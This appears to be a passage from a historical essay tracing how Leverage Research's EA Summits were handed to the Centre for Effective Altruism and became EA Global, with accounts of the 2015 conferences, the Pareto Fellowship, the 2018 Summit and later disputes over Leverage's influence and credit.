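On 11 December, in *Effective Altruism Outreach needs your donations this Christmas!*, Bowerman (2014) wrote on the EA Forum that his team would run EA Global, "a reimagining of last year's EA Summit," meaning the Summit held four months earlier. EA Outreach was due to run out of money the next month, and he was trying to raise £139,000 for all its work in 2015. A colleague explained that most of the funding would go to the conference, promotion for a book by MacAskill and another by Singer, and EA Ventures, a fund for new projects.

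Vaughan later said that EA Outreach's funders included Tallinn, who had probably spoken at the 2013 Summit by video, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who went on to found the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was convicted of fraud after it collapsed.

The original idea was to hold three linked conferences on three continents at the same time. One reader thought people would get more out of the discussions if the events were spread out. A member of the team, probably Vaughan, replied that simultaneous events would make people feel like one community, impress outsiders, and take up less staff time. He added that he was "not confident" and would be happy to be talked out of it. Bowerman worried most that people wouldn't buy tickets and the conference would lose a lot of money.

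The same thread suggests that the person consulting "Nevin and Cathleen" was almost certainly Vaughan. Copies of the thread omit the name of the person who wrote that reply, but the writer was vetting the people who would run the events and planned to hire an event planner. Three days earlier, Bowerman had told another reader that Vaughan "is leading on EA Global." Bowerman also said he would pass some questions to Vaughan. The reader who prompted the reply had assumed that Tyler Alterman, who then worked at Leverage, was in charge. But Alterman is unlikely to have written it, since he would have had little reason to present talking to his own colleagues as a special advantage.

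Alterman was nonetheless close to the project. Bowerman knew of nobody else outside his team who worked full-time on promoting effective altruism, and he wrote that Alterman "practically feels like part of the team!" So at least three people passed Leverage's experience on to the new organizers.

### Reasons and terms

Anders wrote in 2018 that Leverage "handed off the EA Summit series to CEA," which renamed it, and that Leverage then helped with operations for the 2015 conference. CEA agrees in *Mistakes we've made*, a public list of its failings, where it credits Leverage with starting the series and says that Leverage "passed" it on in 2015. The decision to hand it over must date from 2014, since Bowerman announced the new conference that December.

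Neither account gives a reason for the handover or mentions an agreement or a payment, and no document setting out terms has turned up. The most likely reason is that Leverage no longer needed to run conferences. According to Hesketh-Rowe, Leverage had gone ahead with them because its leaders thought other organizations would neglect movement-building. By December 2014 CEA had a team for movement-building, and Leverage had decided in June to concentrate on psychological training.

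Peter Hurford, who now uses the surname Wildeford, responded to Bowerman's appeal by asking whether CEA was becoming too central and said it would be bad for it to be "a single point of failure for the movement." Another commenter raised the same concern about the Summit, writing that it sounded as if CEA was taking the event over from Leverage, though that would make sense if it would not have happened otherwise.

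Bowerman accepted the general point. He called CEA "an increasingly key node" and said it was reforming its governance so that projects could start, end or leave more easily. The Life You Can Save and Animal Charity Evaluators had already left. Someone else at CEA disagreed with Hurford, arguing that CEA had a smaller share than ever before of the people working on effective altruism, partly because GiveWell had grown faster.

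Neither of them answered the point about the Summit. The staff member also missed part of the worry, because an organization can employ a shrinking share of a movement's workers and still control the one event where everybody meets. But Leverage had held the same control for two years, and there is no sign that it objected to giving it up.

The reader who asked about the organizers' experience also thought that several loosely supervised events under one name could damage the movement's reputation "if something weird happens," and that this had been a risk even at the 2014 Summit. Vaughan replied that more locations made an incident more likely but less harmful. He argued that people could treat a problem at one of three events as an isolated case, whereas a problem in 2014 would have happened at what he called the only gathering of the year.

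### EA Global in 2015

When the organizers announced the dates, they still described the event as that year's Summit under a new name. They had dropped the idea of holding the conferences simultaneously. The first conference was at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August, followed by others in Melbourne on 14–16 August and Oxford on 28–30 August.

Tara MacAulay, a former head of CEA, said in a later comment that Vaughan had led the planning and that Peter Buckley had helped organize the conferences as a CEA employee. Leverage contributed advice and lent CEA work space. Alterman gave attendees a talk on how to get the most out of the event, which CEA later posted as *Tyler Alterman succeeding at EA Global*. He told them to make plans, update them and "punch their plans in the mouth."

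The Mountain View conference was the largest. Its speakers included Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and MacAskill, according to *Effective Altruism Global*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. The speakers at the other two were less famous. Fistula Foundation, a charity that helps poor women in Africa and Asia, describes its chief executive's talk at the Oxford event in *CEO Kate Grant Speaks at Oxford University* (2015). One attendee remembered the Melbourne event as small and simple, with carrot sticks, corn chips and hummus to eat.

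AI had been on the programme at both Summits, but in 2015 it brought the conference bad publicity. Dylan Matthews of the news site Vox attended the Mountain View event, which included a panel on AI. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), he thought the dominance of white men from the technology industry was pulling the movement away from global poverty and towards an "artificial-intelligence apocalypse." He wrote that the movement's computer science majors had convinced one another that research in their own field would do the most to save the world.

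A forum commenter who had talked to people about the event later offered a milder explanation. The programme leaned moderately towards AI because the organizers had got Musk, most participants were already keen on the subject, and a minority went around calling global poverty "a rounding error." The commenter thought any one of these would have been fine, but together they left some guests feeling misled. These memories were vague and second-hand, but they fit with holding the biggest event in Silicon Valley. Matthews's article gave no indication that there were two more conferences that month.

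At the end of 2015 EA Outreach reported that total attendance had risen by 400% over the 2014 Summit, which taken literally means five times as many people. If 175 people had come in 2014, as the organizers forecast, the 2015 total would have been 875, or about 290 per conference. That agrees with the organizers' statement that each event had only "a few hundred" places, but it doesn't confirm the forecast, because 200 to 400 people at each conference would imply anywhere from 120 to 240 in 2014. Some people may also have been counted twice, since the organizers had encouraged them to attend more than one conference. Most of the growth came from having three events, since on these figures the average conference in 2015 was about two-thirds larger than the 2014 Summit.

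The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later admitted a different failing from the one Matthews described. It said that EA Global had lacked strong content on animal advocacy in 2015 and 2016, because the organizers were not active in that field and had not sought enough advice, and that some people who worked on animals felt unvalued. As early as the announcement of the 2015 dates, a commenter pointed out that the American event clashed with the National Animal Rights Conference. CEA hired a consultant on animal advocacy in 2017 and has consulted a panel of experts on different causes since 2018. It has admitted giving too much space to AI in a 2018 handbook, but its list of mistakes does not include a similar admission about EA Global.

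In 2016 CEA had the poor ticket sales that Bowerman had feared for 2015. It had committed itself to a large conference and had trouble with its email system. Its staff then promoted the event with fake deadlines and with emails sent in the names of people who had not checked the contents. CEA now calls these messages dishonest. In 2017 it made its London conference more selective partway through admissions, which confused people who remembered how hard it had tried to sell them tickets the year before.

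### The Pareto Fellowship

Leverage was still represented at EA Global after the handover. The EA Global (2016) schedule for that August's conference in Berkeley lists a session by Anders on developing new hypotheses, and tables where people could ask about Leverage and about Paradigm Academy. Anders and Nevin Freeman were both at the Paradigm table, which makes it still more likely that Freeman was the "Nevin" whom Vaughan consulted.

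The two organizations worked together more closely that summer on the Pareto Fellowship, a CEA programme for promising students and people early in their careers. About 20 fellows, mostly of undergraduate age, stayed in a Leverage house for around three months. They took trainings and then did a project with a mentor. Leverage and Paradigm did much of the teaching. At least one former fellow said that some fellows did not know Leverage was involved until they arrived.

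The interviews upset some applicants. One posted an account, based on notes taken right after the call, in *Leverage Research*, a thread started by an anonymous critic (throwaway, 2018). Buckley and Alterman first asked what the applicant would do if Peter Singer gave a great argument for something effective but socially unacceptable, without saying what the argument was. They then spent about 25 minutes teaching "belief reporting," an introspective technique in which the applicant had to complete sentences aloud. Finally, they asked for the applicant's unfiltered intuition about what would happen to humanity, and ended the call without follow-up questions. The applicant felt "humiliated and manipulated." A second applicant confirmed the part about belief reporting and objected that it required a great deal of trust from someone trying to impress an employer.

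The Centre for Effective Altruism accepts much of this criticism. It says that two of its American staff ran the fellowship, and that its leaders were not watching them closely and should have intervened sooner. It also says that the programme differed from what applicants expected partly because of tensions inside CEA, and that participants generally rated the Leverage and Paradigm material well. According to another account, most fellows found the fellowship very useful in some ways and "weird and sketchy and maybe harmful" in others. Several fellows later went to work for Leverage. CEA did not run the fellowship again.

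### The Summit of 2018

In August 2018, Paradigm Academy hosted an event that again used the name "EA Summit". CEA did not organize it but sent a speaker and, according to its *CEA update, August 2018* (2018), gave it a grant. MacAulay also contributed some of her own money. She said that the main organizers included Buckley, who had by then left CEA, and Mindy McTeigue, and that they wanted more movement-building. Anders gave, or at least intended to give, a talk on planning ambitious projects, and said Leverage itself would not officially present anything.

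A week before the event, the user throwaway posted a list of complaints about Leverage so that people could decide whether to attend. They wrote that Leverage had used over 100 person-years of work and had little to show for it. They counted the Summits of 2013 and 2014 among its larger outputs. They also accused Leverage of planning to replace its name if its reputation became too bad, and suggested that Paradigm was the replacement.

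Anders apologized for the lack of transparency and explained that he ran both Leverage, which did research, and Paradigm, which did training. Jeff Kaufman, a longtime member of the movement, accepted that the second name was not meant to mislead. But he thought it reasonable to judge Paradigm by Leverage because they shared so much staff and culture.

Anders also defended Leverage with an argument that depended on the summits. He wrote that even if all its research was worthless, its movement-building was so valuable that Leverage would still compare well with an average charity, after counting the other work its staff could have done. In response, one commenter guessed that Leverage had spent about 3% of its time on movement-building. They argued that if more than 3% of its staff would otherwise have worked for effective altruism organizations, Leverage had taken more from the movement than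 it gave.

The commenter's arithmetic depends on the doubtful assumption that an hour spent on a summit is worth no more than an hour at any other organization in the movement. On these figures, Leverage spent about three person-years on the summits, the Retreat and THINK together, which seems little time for starting a conference series that lasted. But Anders did not give a figure for the summits' value either, and he left readers to do the calculation. Crediting Leverage with all of that value would also require assuming that nobody else would have started a conference, which is hard to believe after about 2014.

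MacAulay did not think Leverage or Paradigm was a good use of effective altruists' time or money, but she had found a Paradigm training weekend surprisingly useful and considered the hostility towards both organizations "unwarranted."

### Whether Leverage ran CEA in 2018

Oliver Habryka, who led EA Global at CEA in its early years and now runs LessWrong, has said that Leverage "approximately succeeded at a corporate takeover of CEA" by placing both its chief executive and its second-in-command. Others have written that Leverage gained full control. The chief executive was Hesketh-Rowe. The EA Newsletter (2018) reported the promotion from chief operating officer that spring. Habryka did not name the second-in-command in that remark, but other commenters usually mean Vaughan.

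Both have denied being involved with Leverage before they left CEA. Hesketh-Rowe's comments from September 2019 broadly support her denial. She wrote that she spent the summer after leaving CEA working out what to do next, and chose Leverage after at least five months of discussions and research. Max Dalton had become CEA's interim director in January, so those five months would fall after she stopped running CEA. But she also said that she had already used Leverage's and Paradigm's introspection techniques and found them extremely useful.

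Vaughan was close to Leverage while still at CEA. In August 2018 Anders wrote that Vaughan had persuaded him the month before to take a new approach to public relations. CEA also acknowledges that "a few staff" worked on projects for both organizations at the same time, without naming them.

This evidence shows that people sympathetic to Leverage held senior posts at CEA for about a year, but not that Leverage put them there or directed them, which is what "takeover" implies. CEA had five executive directors or chief executives between 2016 and 2019, and by its own account its board gave them too little oversight, so a few people could quickly change its attitude to Leverage. The change did not last, and CEA says that it has not worked with Leverage since 2018 and that doing so had caused significant disagreement among its staff.

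### The argument over credit

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage, published a first-person account of psychological harm there. Anders responded with a public letter that expressed sympathy for former members who had bad experiences.

That year Habryka also wrote that CEA had "straightforwardly misrepresented" the movement's history and "sometimes even lied" to avoid mentioning Leverage. His example, which he gave from memory, was a talk by MacAskill and Ord on the history of effective altruism. He probably meant their opening talk at EA Global in 2016, which was on that subject, but he did not quote the passage he objected to.

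Another commenter suggested, more sympathetically, that people at CEA might have suspected Leverage was dangerous without having evidence they could share. They might then have avoided the subject because crediting Leverage with the Summits would have sounded like an endorsement and might have drawn more people to it. The commenter still thought they should not have given talks on the movement's history if they couldn't describe it accurately. Habryka replied that this was part of the reason, and that they also wanted to protect CEA's reputation.

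There is better evidence that CEA left out Leverage's role than that it lied about it. CEA's list of mistakes used to describe the Pareto Fellowship without mentioning Leverage. After readers complained in 2021, CEA said it was working on an update, and the list now covers Leverage's part in the fellowship and its role in starting the conference series. A list of mistakes is an odd place for CEA to credit Leverage with founding its main event, and few people who attend EA Global are likely to read it.

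CEA's more prominent accounts still tend to leave Leverage out. *10 years of EA Global* (2025), a collection of staff memories, dates the series from 2015 and mentions neither Leverage nor the Summits. That date is reasonable, since EA Global got its name that year. But the introduction also says the conference began as "an experiment to bring together a nascent, primarily virtual community," although people from that community had already spent a week in a house together two years earlier. Amy Labenz, who directs CEA's events, is more careful in the same post, calling 2016 "only the project's second year at CEA."

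By August 2025 CEA had run 24 EA Global conferences, with more than 18,000 attendees since 2018 in five cities and online. Attendees gave them an average rating of 8.6 out of 10. CEA was then taking applications for another in New York that October, and 14 other conferences were planned for the rest of the year. A March 2026 version of the encyclopedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki still lists CEA as the organizer, and its history of the series begins with the 2013 Summit.
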